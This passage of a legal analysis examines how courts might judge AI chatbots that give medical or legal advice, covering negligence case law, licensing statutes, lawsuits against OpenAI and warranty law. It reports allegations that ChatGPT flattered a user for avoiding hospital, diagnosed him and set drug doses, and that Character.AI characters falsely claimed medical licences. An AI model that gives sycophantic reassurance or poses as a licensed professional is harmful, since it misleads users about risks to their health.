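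Contract claims may be different. In *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017), Lord Justice Jackson in the Court of Appeal left open whether a professional's experience should count when a client sues for breach of contract, because the client may have chosen the professional for that experience. A patient in a public hospital usually has no such choice. The man with chest pain is more like the client, since he chose the health assistant from several products, possibly for its name.

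### A jeweller, a herbalist, a junior doctor and a chiropractor

Sellers of general assistants would cite *Philips v William Whiteley Ltd* (1938). A store sent a woman to a jeweller to have her ears pierced, and she developed an abscess. Mr Justice Goddard held that a jeweller does not hold himself out as a surgeon, and that a customer who wants a surgeon's skill must go to a surgeon. They would argue that, by the same reasoning, someone who asks a general assistant about chest pain can't expect a cardiologist's answer.

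The woman had sued the store, which won partly because the jeweller had taken all reasonable steps against infection. Piercing ears is also fairly ordinary work for a jeweller. *The Standard of Care Applicable to Practitioners of Alternative Medicine* (2001) describes a Malaysian case with the opposite result. A traditional healer operated twice on a patient's eye, and the patient lost the sight in it. The healer had not claimed to be a surgeon, but the court held him liable for doing work that needed a surgeon's training. A general assistant that tells the man he has strained a muscle is closer to the healer than to the jeweller. If it instead told him that chest pressure with an aching arm can be a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance, it would be doing only what anyone with a first-aid leaflet can do.

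In Shakoor v Situ, an English case from 2000, the court had to decide what standard applies to someone who openly practises outside orthodox medicine. Abdul Shakoor went to a Chinese herbalist about harmless fatty lumps under his skin. He took nine doses of a traditional remedy, suffered a rare reaction and died of liver failure. His widow wanted the herbalist judged as an orthodox doctor, and the herbalist wanted to be judged only by the standards of Chinese herbal medicine. The judge, Bernard Livesey, rejected both positions. He held that a patient who chooses an alternative practitioner cannot complain that he did not get an orthodox one. But a herbalist working in Britain knows that patients who react badly will end up in orthodox hospitals, so he must check, directly or through a professional association, that nothing in the medical journals should change what he prescribes. The widow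 lost because the warnings the journals had carried would not have persuaded an ordinary careful general practitioner that the remedy was too dangerous.

A company that says its assistant "supports" doctors without replacing them is in roughly the herbalist's position. It can say that it never offered a doctor's consultation, but it can't excuse an error by saying that it doesn't read *Nature Medicine*. Once Ramaswamy and colleagues published their results on asthma and ketoacidosis, OpenAI would have had to consider them even by the herbalist's standard, and its later testing with physicians would be evidence that it did. Livesey's point about the patient's choice helps the company less than it helped the herbalist, because Mr Shakoor had turned away from orthodox medicine, whereas a user of ChatGPT Health is relying on a product whose maker advertises how many physicians shaped it.

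A company probably could not excuse its product's errors by pleading that the product is new, because the Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument about inexperience in Wilsher v Essex (1987). In that case, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which led to misleading monitor readings, and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. Lord Justice Mustill held that the duty depends on the task a person takes on, however little experience he has. The majority tied the standard to the post, so a beginner in a specialised unit must perform as a competent holder of that post would. The junior doctor was not found negligent, because he had asked a senior registrar to check his work, but the registrar was found negligent for missing the mistake. The equivalent for an AI system is escalation, and Wilsher suggests that timely escalation can satisfy the duty even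 when the system could not have reached the right answer alone.

In the 2017 hospital case, the court applied the same principle to a failure very like those in the triage studies. An ambulance brought a 13-month-old girl to hospital before dawn after her parents saw her eyes rolling. The junior doctor asked why they had come, heard about several days of fever, diagnosed a respiratory infection and sent the family home. The girl had meningitis, which left her with brain damage and profound deafness. The trial judge thought that only an experienced doctor would have asked the further question that revealed the rolling eyes. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision because taking a history is a basic skill at every level of seniority. The doctor had assumed that parents always volunteer anything frightening. Chatbot users leave out important details too, so a health assistant that reassures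 the man without asking whether he is sweating or short of breath makes the same mistake.

Brown v. Shyne is the closest of these cases to the health assistant, because the defendant claimed a skill that the state had not licensed him to use. A woman with laryngitis went to a chiropractor in Utica, New York, and was partly paralysed after the ninth treatment. The New York Court of Appeals (1926) held that a jury could judge him by "the degree of skill and care which he claimed to possess", and that he had to meet the standards of people who treat patients lawfully. But it overturned her $10,000 award because the trial judge had let the jury treat the missing licence as evidence of negligence, and the majority reasoned that a licence gives nobody additional skill. New York has since changed that rule by statute.

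The dissenting judge objected that the majority was protecting an unlicensed man with the doctors' standard although the legislature had forbidden him to practise. He had a point, because a defendant judged as a professional can also use a professional's defences. Two years later, in *Monahan v. Devinny*, a New York court followed the decision, classed a claim against unlicensed practitioners as malpractice, and found that the time limit for malpractice had expired. An AI company judged as a doctor could argue, under Bolam, that some responsible doctors would have given the same reply. That defence might work for the asthma vignette without measurements, where physicians disagreed, but it would not work for the man with pressure in his chest and an ache in his arm.

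### Liability for careless statements

The man with chest pain suffered a physical injury, which ordinary negligence covers. The lawyer with the invented case is more likely to lose money, perhaps through a fine or an angry client, and courts have been slower to compensate people for money lost through careless words. The House of Lords allowed for such claims in Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963). An advertising agency asked a client's bank whether the client could pay its bills, and the bank replied that it was good for its ordinary business. The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The Law Lords accepted that someone with a special skill who undertakes to use it for another person can owe that person a duty of care in what they say, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its reply "without responsibility".

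AI companies attach similar disclaimers to their answers. In *Chatbots duty of care*, Wong doubts that a general disclaimer would always be enough, since a person who sold detailed legal or medical advice could not reduce her duty to nothing that way. He expects English courts to look at everything the provider has said about what the chatbot can do, and to ask what purpose those statements served. He suggests that a company that markets an "intelligent assistant" may owe roughly the service of a human secretary. He would not count every claim a chatbot makes about itself, because users can manipulate chatbots into saying almost anything.

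Purpose can also limit the seller's liability. In Khan v Meadows (2021), one of the two Supreme Court decisions on which Wong relies, a woman consulted a doctor to learn whether she carried the gene for haemophilia. The doctor wrongly reassured her, and her son was born with both haemophilia and autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the haemophilia, but the doctor had to pay only the costs of that condition, because the purpose of the consultation was to address that risk. Similarly, the seller of a tool advertised for legal research might not be liable if it gave a lawyer a wrong answer about chest pain.

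In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

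Rivers went through the usual elements: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. He spent the least effort on carelessness. Air Canada had offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers concluded from the wrong answer and the airline's weak excuses that it had not taken reasonable care. A company with thorough test records might have a stronger defence. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether a properly drafted disclaimer would protect a company.

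Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to fellow private lawyers as a low-level ruling with rather superficial analysis. Both descriptions are fair. The case was also easier than one about medicine, because Air Canada was the best possible authority on its own refund policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to verify one part of a company's website against another, and this is the part of the decision most useful to other claimants. That reasoning would help the man with chest pain much more than the lawyer, whose job includes checking citations.

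A negligence claim can succeed even when the person who made the error professed no expertise. Michael Darnley went to a London emergency department with a head injury, and the receptionist told him to expect a wait of four to five hours, although a nurse would have assessed him within about half an hour. According to NHS Resolution's *Supreme Court Judgment* (2018), he left after 19 minutes, deteriorated at home and suffered permanent injury that prompt treatment would have avoided. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, the Supreme Court held that giving him this misleading information was negligent, since it was foreseeable that a patient who expected a long wait might leave. The hospital already owed Darnley a duty because he was its patient, and a chatbot company would dispute that it owes its users a similar one. But the case shows that a modest job description does not excuse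 giving people dangerous misinformation.

### A careful developer or a careful doctor

Holding out is simple to apply to the chiropractor because he both claimed the skill and gave the treatment. With an AI system, the company makes the claim and the model writes the reply. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in *Operational Agency* that current law treats AI as property, which owes no duties and can't be sued, so the company is the defendant. A court could ask whether the company trained, tested and monitored the system as a careful developer would, or it could compare the reply the man got with what a careful doctor would have written.

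The choice can decide the case. Suppose a company's system misses one heart attack in 1,000, while doctors reading the same messages miss one in 100. A court that asks whether the developer was careful would probably find for the company, but a court that asks whether a careful doctor would have advised the man to rest would find for him.

The best argument for the developer standard is that negligence concerns choices. Nobody at the company read the man's message. Its staff made the choices that mattered months earlier, when they decided which symptoms to test and how cautious to make the model. If the company must pay whenever a reply falls below a doctor's standard, however well it made those choices, it is under something close to strict liability. Courts and legislatures can impose that openly through product law if they want it. Bryan Choi's work on software malpractice also focuses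 on the developer. In *Software as a Profession* (2020), he argued that courts should judge software developers by their profession's customary practice, as they judge doctors, because even good practice leaves serious errors. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he was more reluctant to give AI modellers the same deference while their field's norms are still unsettled. That reluctance seems right, because a Bolam test for AI developers would let a handful of competing companies define responsible practice for themselves.

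The argument for the doctor standard starts with what the user relied on. In *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), Claudia Haupt starts from the relationship between adviser and client, in which people go to professionals for knowledge they lack and so can't judge the advice they get. A client is just as dependent when software replaces the professional. Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposes that when a machine takes over a human task, courts look at what the computer did instead of how its maker designed it. This approach also makes a case much easier to prove, since the man has the reply on his phone, while the test records are on the company's servers.

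A good average doesn't excuse a human professional either. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside one patient cannot defend herself by pointing to 999 successful operations. Her employer is also liable, even if it hired her with great care. In the hospital case, Jackson wrote that a health trust is liable if the doctor it puts in a post lacks the skill the task requires, and a company that offers a model under the name "Health" has done something very similar. The comparison is imperfect because the employer is liable for the surgeon's own negligence, and a model can't be negligent. Rivers avoided this problem by treating the chatbot as part of the company's website, though his case concerned a refund policy, not a diagnosis.

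For a reply within the advertised job, the doctor standard is the stronger one, provided the court compares the system with a competent clinician who can only read the man's message, ask questions and write back. A comparison with a doctor in a clinic would be unfair, because that doctor could also listen to his heart and take an electrocardiogram. The clinician who only had his messages couldn't diagnose him either, but she would send him to hospital. The developer's testing would still matter for unusual cases, where even good clinicians would disagree about the reply.

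General-purpose chatbots are a harder case because their sellers don't claim to be clinicians. Chun (2023) saw few ways to hold AI providers accountable for bad medical advice. The lawyer for Scott Winters, the former pastor suing OpenAI, still has to make his accusation conditional, saying that if ChatGPT were a physician, it would be guilty of malpractice (quoted in MDLinx, *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, 2026). Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon agree that malpractice standards do not apply to algorithms and add that no court has yet defined a reasonable AI system (Petrie-Flom Center, *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, 2026). They propose clinical practice as the benchmark even for general chatbots, at least for illicit drugs. Doctors may not prescribe such drugs but may counsel patients who use them, so a chatbot should answer a question about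 a dangerous interaction accurately and refer the user to an addiction specialist, since refusing to answer would drive the user to worse sources.

Etkin and Joralemon base this on what the systems do rather than what their sellers call them. The rule about superior knowledge in the Iowa wall case supports them. OpenAI has had physicians grade thousands of ChatGPT's health answers, so it knows far more about how its general assistant handles chest pain than the father knew about retaining walls. It would have to use that knowledge even if it had never launched a health product.

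## Licensing laws and the lawsuits over chatbot medical and legal advice

Licensing laws give injured users another way to sue over a general assistant, because a person can break one by doing a doctor's work without claiming to be a doctor. In most negligence cases the jury decides the standard of care, meaning what a careful person would have done, but a statute such as a licensing law can set it instead. If a driver without headlights hits a child at night, the child's lawyer can cite the law that requires headlights, and the driver then has to justify breaking it. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Several people who blame ChatGPT for an injury or a death now accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

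### What Scott Winters alleges

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Scott Winters, the former pastor who sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The following account gives his side of the case, from his lawyers' complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*.

Winters started using ChatGPT in June 2024, mostly for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. He had chronic gut and prostate problems that he felt doctors had dismissed. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was interpreting his test results and writing him a dosing schedule for two supplements, and it mentioned doctors less and less.

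On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one while preaching. Emergency staff came to the church and found him stable. ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It wrote him a recovery plan, approved of his staying in a recliner, told him when to take a prescription drug and encouraged him to combine two antidepressants. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". In July he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was very likely "not something dangerous". Then, on 13 July, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him.

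His doctors thought that lack of movement had probably caused the clots. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If he already had clots on 4 June, before he began resting in the recliner, then resting there didn't start them. But a doctor who examined him in June might have found them, so the same opinion supports his claim that ChatGPT kept him from getting help in time.

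Winters used GPT-4o, a general model, and had his embolism six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The closest thing to health advertising in the complaint is a statement from August 2024 that models like GPT-4o "can widen access to health-related information", which is much weaker than an offer to diagnose. His case therefore depends much more on what ChatGPT did than on how OpenAI described it.

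OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is neither a doctor nor a substitute for medical care, a point about how the product is described. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that blaming chatbots for all of a person's medical decisions oversimplifies a larger problem, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026).

### The four elements of the presumption

In California, negligence per se comes from the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669*. A court presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if four things are true:

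1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused a death or an injury.
3. The harm resulted from the kind of event the statute was designed to prevent.
4. The injured person belonged to the class of people the statute was meant to protect.

The jury normally decides the first two and the judge the last two, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction. If Winters proves all four, OpenAI can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonably prudent person who wanted to comply with the law would have done. If he fails, the jury can still find OpenAI negligent on ordinary evidence of negligence, without the presumption.

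For the violation, Winters relies mainly on section 2052 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, which makes it a crime for anyone without the right licence to advertise or hold themselves out as treating the sick. The section also applies to an unlicensed person who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" any physical or mental condition. This second part applies even to someone who doesn't claim to be a doctor, so OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT isn't one is a weak defence against it.

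The ban also applies to corporations and other artificial entities, as the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Actions re Unlicensed Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2011) explains. A harder question is whether a company diagnoses someone when its software writes the diagnosis and no employee knows about it. A medical encyclopaedia describes diseases and treatments without practising medicine. New York's highest court accepted a similar distinction for legal advice in 1967. It held that Norman Dacey's book *How to Avoid Probate!* was not unlicensed legal practice, because a book for the general public doesn't advise a particular client. The replies that Winters describes are much more personal than a book, since in them ChatGPT interpreted his blood pressure readings, named his condition and told him when to take his pills.

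OpenAI could also point out that Winters lives in Florida. Section 2052 refers to treating the sick "in this state", though that phrase does not clearly limit the part about diagnosing. The complaint also confusingly alleges "fatal injury within this State", even though Winters survived.

California also exempts some unlicensed practitioners, such as homeopaths, from section 2052. They have to tell clients that they are not licensed doctors, and they lose the exemption if they do certain dangerous things, including telling someone to stop taking a prescribed drug or wilfully diagnosing and treating someone in a way that risks serious harm. Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI doesn't qualify, but its lawyers wrote in the complaint that OpenAI "did not" do either of those two things, presumably by mistake. They also allege that OpenAI never disclosed that GPT-4o had no licence. OpenAI could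 answer that nobody expects a chatbot to have one, but the exemption requires written disclosure even to clients who already know.

Licensing cases often fail on the second element, causation. Following the reasoning in Brown v. Shyne, the chiropractor's case, OpenAI can argue that a wrong answer caused the harm, rather than the lack of a license, because the same answer from a licensed doctor would have been just as harmful.

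That argument is weaker for software than for the chiropractor, who could have obeyed the law by getting a licence and then giving the same treatment. OpenAI can't do that, because only a licensed "natural person" may practise medicine in California, according to the Medical Board of California (2026). It can comply only by stopping ChatGPT from diagnosing and treating people, and a version that declined to diagnose Winters would not have told him he had dysautonomia. He would still have to prove that he would then have seen a doctor. People at his church had already urged him to go to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse, so he was rejecting good advice from elsewhere. He alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him to reject it.

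On the third element, the LSU Law Center's *Negligence Per Se* supports OpenAI. In its example, a physician injures a patient while practising without a current licence, and the patient can't rely on negligence per se because licensing laws are not meant to protect particular patients from malpractice. This makes sense for a trained doctor who forgot to renew her licence, since she is still competent, but less sense for a practitioner who never qualified, because one obvious reason to license doctors is to keep untrained people from treating the sick. A California judge who accepts that reason could find the third element satisfied. The fourth would then be fairly easy for a patient in California to satisfy, though harder for one in Florida.

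Even if Winters establishes all four elements, section 2052 is a poor source for a standard of accuracy. It doesn't specify how often a system may be wrong, and a correct diagnosis violates it as much as an incorrect one. A chatbot's maker would violate it whenever the chatbot diagnosed anyone, even if the chatbot missed fewer embolisms than doctors do. OpenAI could cite Ramirez v. Plough (1993), in which the California Supreme Court explained that courts do not adopt a statutory standard that would impose liability without fault.

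The presumption would put more pressure on OpenAI to make ChatGPT decline to answer than to make it accurate. Winters asks the court to order "hard-coded refusals" for questions about diagnosis and treatment. He also wants ChatGPT to end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. Ending the conversation could help the man with chest pain if the last message told him to call an ambulance, but merely refusing to discuss his symptoms would not make him any safer.

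### The California law that came too late

Winters also relies on a newer California statute, *Business and Professions Code section 4999.9*. Its two main provisions both cover an AI system's "advertising or functionality". One lets the state enforce its existing restrictions on professional titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. The other bans any term or phrase implying that a system's advice is "provided by a natural person in possession of the appropriate license or certificate". Each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can ask a court for an injunction.

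The statute took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after Winters' embolism. The governor approved the bill that created it, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), on 11 October 2025, also after the embolism. The complaint gives the correct date for the statute but still alleges that OpenAI violated it.

California courts sometimes apply a clarifying statute to earlier events, so Winters could argue that the new law only restated the old one. Staff of the Medical Board of California wrote in its *Legislative Analysis* (2025) that, for medicine, existing law already prohibited the conduct the bill covers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) also describes part of the bill as a clarification. But if the old law already covered this conduct, the new section adds little to his claim under section 2052.

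The law's wording is also a problem for him, because the complaint quotes many of ChatGPT's messages but none in which it claims to be human or to hold a licence. His lawyers argue that its confident tone and its use of his medical history implied such a claim. On that reading, almost any specific answer to a medical question would break the law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's author had a narrower aim and gave the example of a "nurse advice" chat box, which people should be able to trust has a human nurse behind it. A clinic that runs a general model under a nurse's name would be in serious trouble under section 4999.9. The name ChatGPT Health probably wouldn't break that section, because "health" isn't a licensed title and doesn't suggest a human being.

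The court has grouped Winters' case with other suits against OpenAI in a coordinated proceeding called "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to *AI in Health Care*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. This is the latest reported step, and it does not decide whether any of his claims can succeed.

### Other suits over medical and legal advice

Two months before Winters sued, the parents of Sam Nelson, a California university student, sued OpenAI over his death from an accidental overdose in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of drugs. Like Winters, they accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license and want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, ArentFox Schiff reports. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was still working on ChatGPT's safety.

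In October 2026 David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, brought a similar claim. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, so section 4999.9 came too late to apply to his case either.

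The epilepsy suit, filed later that month in a California state court, avoids some of these difficulties. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She died in February 2026, according to Hill's (2026) *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*. Section 4999.9 had taken effect by then, but it could apply only to messages sent from January onwards, and her parents would still need to show that something in those messages implied a licence. Their claim under section 2052 looks stronger, because telling someone to stop a prescribed drug is one way to lose California's exemption for unlicensed practitioners. If the allegations are true, the link between the advice and the harm is also simpler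 than in Winters' case, because stopping seizure medication is a well-known cause of dangerous seizures.

Both users and non-users have sued over unlicensed legal advice. In 2023 a customer of DoNotPay, the seller of the "robot lawyer", brought a proposed class action in San Francisco that accused the company of practising law without a licence. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on the same ground. The insurer alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim turned to ChatGPT, dismissed her lawyer and used the chatbot to draft dozens of filings to try to reopen the dispute. It wants compensation for the cost of responding. If a court applied the fourth element of the California test, Nippon would struggle, because laws against unlicensed legal practice mainly protect clients from bad advice, and Nippon was the woman's opponent.

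An Illinois law firm, also not a customer, had already brought a similar claim against DoNotPay. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm could not show that DoNotPay had caused it any concrete harm. A lawyer who filed a motion citing an invented case would have an injury, but he could hardly argue that the law was meant to protect him from relying on an unlicensed adviser, because he was licensed himself.

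Governments have an easier case when a chatbot explicitly claims to hold a licence. In May 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. According to ArentFox Schiff, the department alleges that some of these characters presented themselves as licensed medical professionals and that one made up a licence number. Unlike Winters, the state doesn't need to find a patient who was hurt, because it is enforcing its own medical licensing law.

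### What triggers the state laws

The newer state laws differ mainly in what a company or its system has to do to break them. The table compares some of them with the much older section 2052.

| Law | Trigger | Does it cover a general assistant that diagnoses but claims no licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon HB 2748 (2025) | An AI system uses a nursing title | No |
| California section 4999.9 (in force 2026) | Advertising or output implies a licence or a licensed human | No, unless a confident tone is enough |
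| Tennessee SB 1580 (2026) | A company advertises or presents an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | No |
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | A provider claims that its system can give professional mental health care, or programs it specifically to do so | Usually not |
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | A company provides or advertises therapy, including through AI, that no licensed professional conducts | Possibly, for mental health |
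| California section 2052 | An unlicensed person claims to practise medicine, or diagnoses or treats someone | Possibly |
| New York S7263 (a bill) | A chatbot gives substantive advice that an unlicensed person could not lawfully give | Yes |

Laws about titles are the easiest to obey, since a company can test whether its system calls itself a nurse and train it to stop. But they don't protect a man with chest pain if the system calls itself an AI assistant and then tells him to rest. Laws about advertising follow the advertised purpose most closely, but they let a company reduce its legal exposure by describing its product more modestly, even if people keep using it the same way.

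Laws about the advice itself protect users whatever the product is called, but they are very broad. The New York bill covers law and medicine among other professions, and telling users that they are talking to a chatbot would not be a defence. A company could comply by declining every question that a doctor or lawyer might answer. That would prevent some bad advice but also a great deal of good advice, and people who can't afford a professional would lose the most.

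### The free-speech objection

OpenAI could also object that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its system's advice as speech. This objection is weak against laws on professional titles, because the amendment does not protect a business that misleads customers about its qualifications. It is stronger against laws that restrict advice.

In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court refused to give professional speech less protection than other speech, though it accepted that states can regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech. Lower courts have struggled to distinguish speech from conduct. Texas disciplined Ron Hines, a retired vet, for advising pet owners online without examining their animals, and a federal appeals court held in 2024 that this violated his right to free speech. A year later, another appeals court was more sympathetic to New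 York's restriction on people without law licences giving free advice on debt-collection suits, ruling that it did not depend on the content of the advice and so needed a less demanding justification.

The Supreme Court strengthened the objection in March 2026. In Chiles v. Salazar, it held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors restricted speech based on viewpoint when applied to a counsellor who only talked to her clients. A licensing law like section 2052 is easier to defend because it applies whatever the adviser's opinion. But OpenAI can now argue more confidently that a medical conversation is speech, even when a licensed professional would normally conduct it.

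It is less certain that a chatbot's output counts as anybody's speech. In 2025, at an early stage of Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that it did. Users still have an interest in receiving accurate medical information, and a state that banned all of it would have to explain why a warning or a referral wouldn't be enough.

The objection matters less to an ordinary negligence claim. In NIFLA the Supreme Court described malpractice suits as a traditional way for states to regulate professionals. So even if Winters lost the argument that ChatGPT needed a licence to discuss his dizziness, he could still argue that OpenAI was careless in how it let ChatGPT discuss it.

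## Warranties, disclaimers and advertising law

To win in negligence, Winters has to persuade a court that OpenAI fell below a standard of care that the court must first work out. A customer who sues for breach of warranty can sometimes skip that argument because the seller has already stated the standard in its marketing. The customer has to prove what the seller promised and that the product fell short, even if the seller built it carefully. Advertising law similarly lets regulators hold a seller to its public claims, even if no customer sues.

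### Promises to the buyer under American law

Nearly every US state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on the sale of goods. It recognises both express and implied warranties.

Under section 2-313, a seller makes an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them or showing a sample, if this becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". Under New York's version of the section, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate, 2014), the seller needn't use the word "guarantee" or intend to make a warranty. A demonstration might count as a sample. If a vendor shows a law firm a system that finds the right case in ten seconds, the firm could argue that the system it receives must do the same. But "merely the seller's opinion or commendation", which lawyers call puffery,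 creates no warranty.

Section 2-314 adds an implied warranty of merchantability when the seller regularly deals in goods of that kind. The goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes and "pass without objection in the trade" (text from Open Casebook). This is a modest standard for AI because every language model makes some things up. A legal tool that occasionally invents a case might pass without objection, but one that invents a case in every third answer probably wouldn't if its competitors did so in every fiftieth.

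The drafters' comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* define the ordinary purposes of goods by how buyers customarily use them. This definition helps people who use general assistants, because so many people ask ChatGPT about their health that answering them is one of its ordinary purposes, whether or not its name includes "health".

Section 2-315 covers fitness for a particular purpose. The New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014) sets two conditions, which must hold when the parties make the contract. The seller must have reason to know the buyer's purpose, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgement to choose something suitable. The comments give the example of shoes, which most people buy for walking on ordinary ground, though a seller may know that one customer wants a pair for climbing mountains. The seller isn't responsible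 for the shoes' fitness for climbing if he has no reason to know about the customer's plans, or if the customer insists on a particular brand instead of relying on his judgement.

A lawyer who tells a sales representative that he needs authority for court motions, and then buys what she recommends, meets both conditions. The man with chest pain probably doesn't, because he subscribed through a web page without telling anyone why and typed his symptoms after the sale. He might have a claim if each monthly renewal is a new contract, since by the sixth month the company would have a long record of his questions about blood pressure, but that argument would be novel.

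A health assistant's name makes the buyer's purpose obvious, but answering health questions is also the product's ordinary purpose, so merchantability may be the right claim. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-315* cites a 1997 state decision, *Stones v. Sears*, that limits the fitness warranty to the specific need for which someone bought the goods. Other courts apply the warranty more broadly. TAG Alliances describes a federal appeals court upholding an award over a lift table that failed in a wet workplace. The buyer used the table in the normal way, but the manufacturer knew about the water.

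### Whether a chatbot subscription counts as goods

Article 2 applies only to goods, meaning things that can move from seller to buyer, and judges have struggled to fit software into that category. In Rottner v. AVG Technologies (2013), a federal court in Massachusetts treated downloaded software as goods. Christopher Rottner had tried a free version of PC TuneUp, which reported critical errors on his computer and recommended the paid version. He bought it, the computer crashed, and he lost his files.

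AVG's licence promised that the program would perform according to its "applicable specification", which AVG had never defined. Whitney and Perkowski (2013) explain in *Court Finds Uniform Commercial Code Applies to Commoditized Software* that the court used AVG's advertisements to determine what the program was supposed to do. AVG had advertised that the program would eliminate freezing and crashing, and the court treated those statements as an express warranty. The court let the claim proceed without deciding whether AVG had broken the promise.

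A chatbot subscription looks more like the product in *Marquette University v. Kuali Inc* (2022), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin. Marquette used Kuali's online software to apply for a federal grant. A bug counted some costs twice, which took the application over the $3.75 million limit, and the agency rejected it. The university sued for nearly $4.5 million. Judge William Duffin accepted that software is generally a good. But because Kuali offered this software almost free to anyone who would run it themselves, he concluded that Marquette's $37,000 a year mainly bought hosting and maintenance, which are services. The UCC therefore did not apply, and the contract limited the university to cancelling and recovering any prepaid fees.

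OpenAI could cite this decision, since ChatGPT also runs on the seller's servers and customers pay for a period of access. A subscriber could reply that he is paying for the model itself, because nobody can download GPT-6 Astra for free and run it at home. That is a good reply, but he still owns nothing, and some courts refuse to treat a software licence as a sale.

Recent amendments to the UCC address transactions that combine goods with services or licences, according to a summary from the Washington State Legislature. The amendments are more likely to help someone who buys a smartwatch with a built-in health assistant than someone who buys the assistant alone. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act has a similar limit. It stops a seller that gives a written warranty from disclaiming all implied warranties, but it covers only tangible consumer products, as Terms.Law's *The Legal Limits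 of Disclaiming Warranties* (2025) explains.

A subscriber whose contract falls outside the UCC loses mainly the implied warranties, since ordinary contract law still enforces express promises. People with free accounts are in a weaker position because they paid nothing and would struggle to show that there was a sale.

### Consumer law in the UK and the EU

The UK and the EU have separate rules for digital products. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content must be of satisfactory quality, match its description and suit any particular purpose that the consumer has made known. In judging quality, a court considers public statements about the content's "specific characteristics" by the trader or the producer, including advertisements. A man with chest pain who bought a health assistant could therefore rely on its advertisement even if he never told the seller why he wanted it.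 The statement doesn't count against the trader if the trader shows that it couldn't have influenced the purchase or that it had been publicly corrected beforehand.

The Act protects people who buy mainly for purposes outside their work, which excludes the lawyer, and its rules on digital content generally apply only if the consumer has paid something. A court might also classify an online chatbot as a service. In Kompaktwerk v LivePerson (2024), an English court treated time-limited access to online software as a service, according to Cook's *SaaS passes “the Ronseal test”*. That decision concerned the rules on commercial agents, as SCL's *The return of the great SaaS debate* points out, so it doesn't settle the question for consumers. If the chatbot is a service, the trader must provide it with reasonable care and skill. Anything the trader tells the consumer about the service also becomes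 part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy.

EU Directive 2019/770 makes the classification much less important, because it covers both digital content and digital services. It usually applies to consumers who provide personal data instead of paying, so it could protect someone who connects his medical records to a free health assistant. It excludes healthcare from health professionals, but not health apps that people get themselves. The product must be fit for the purposes that products of its type normally serve. It must also perform as a consumer can reasonably expect, given public statements by the trader and by firms earlier in the supply chain, particularly in advertising. A company that builds a health app on another firm's model may therefore be held to that firm's advertising too.

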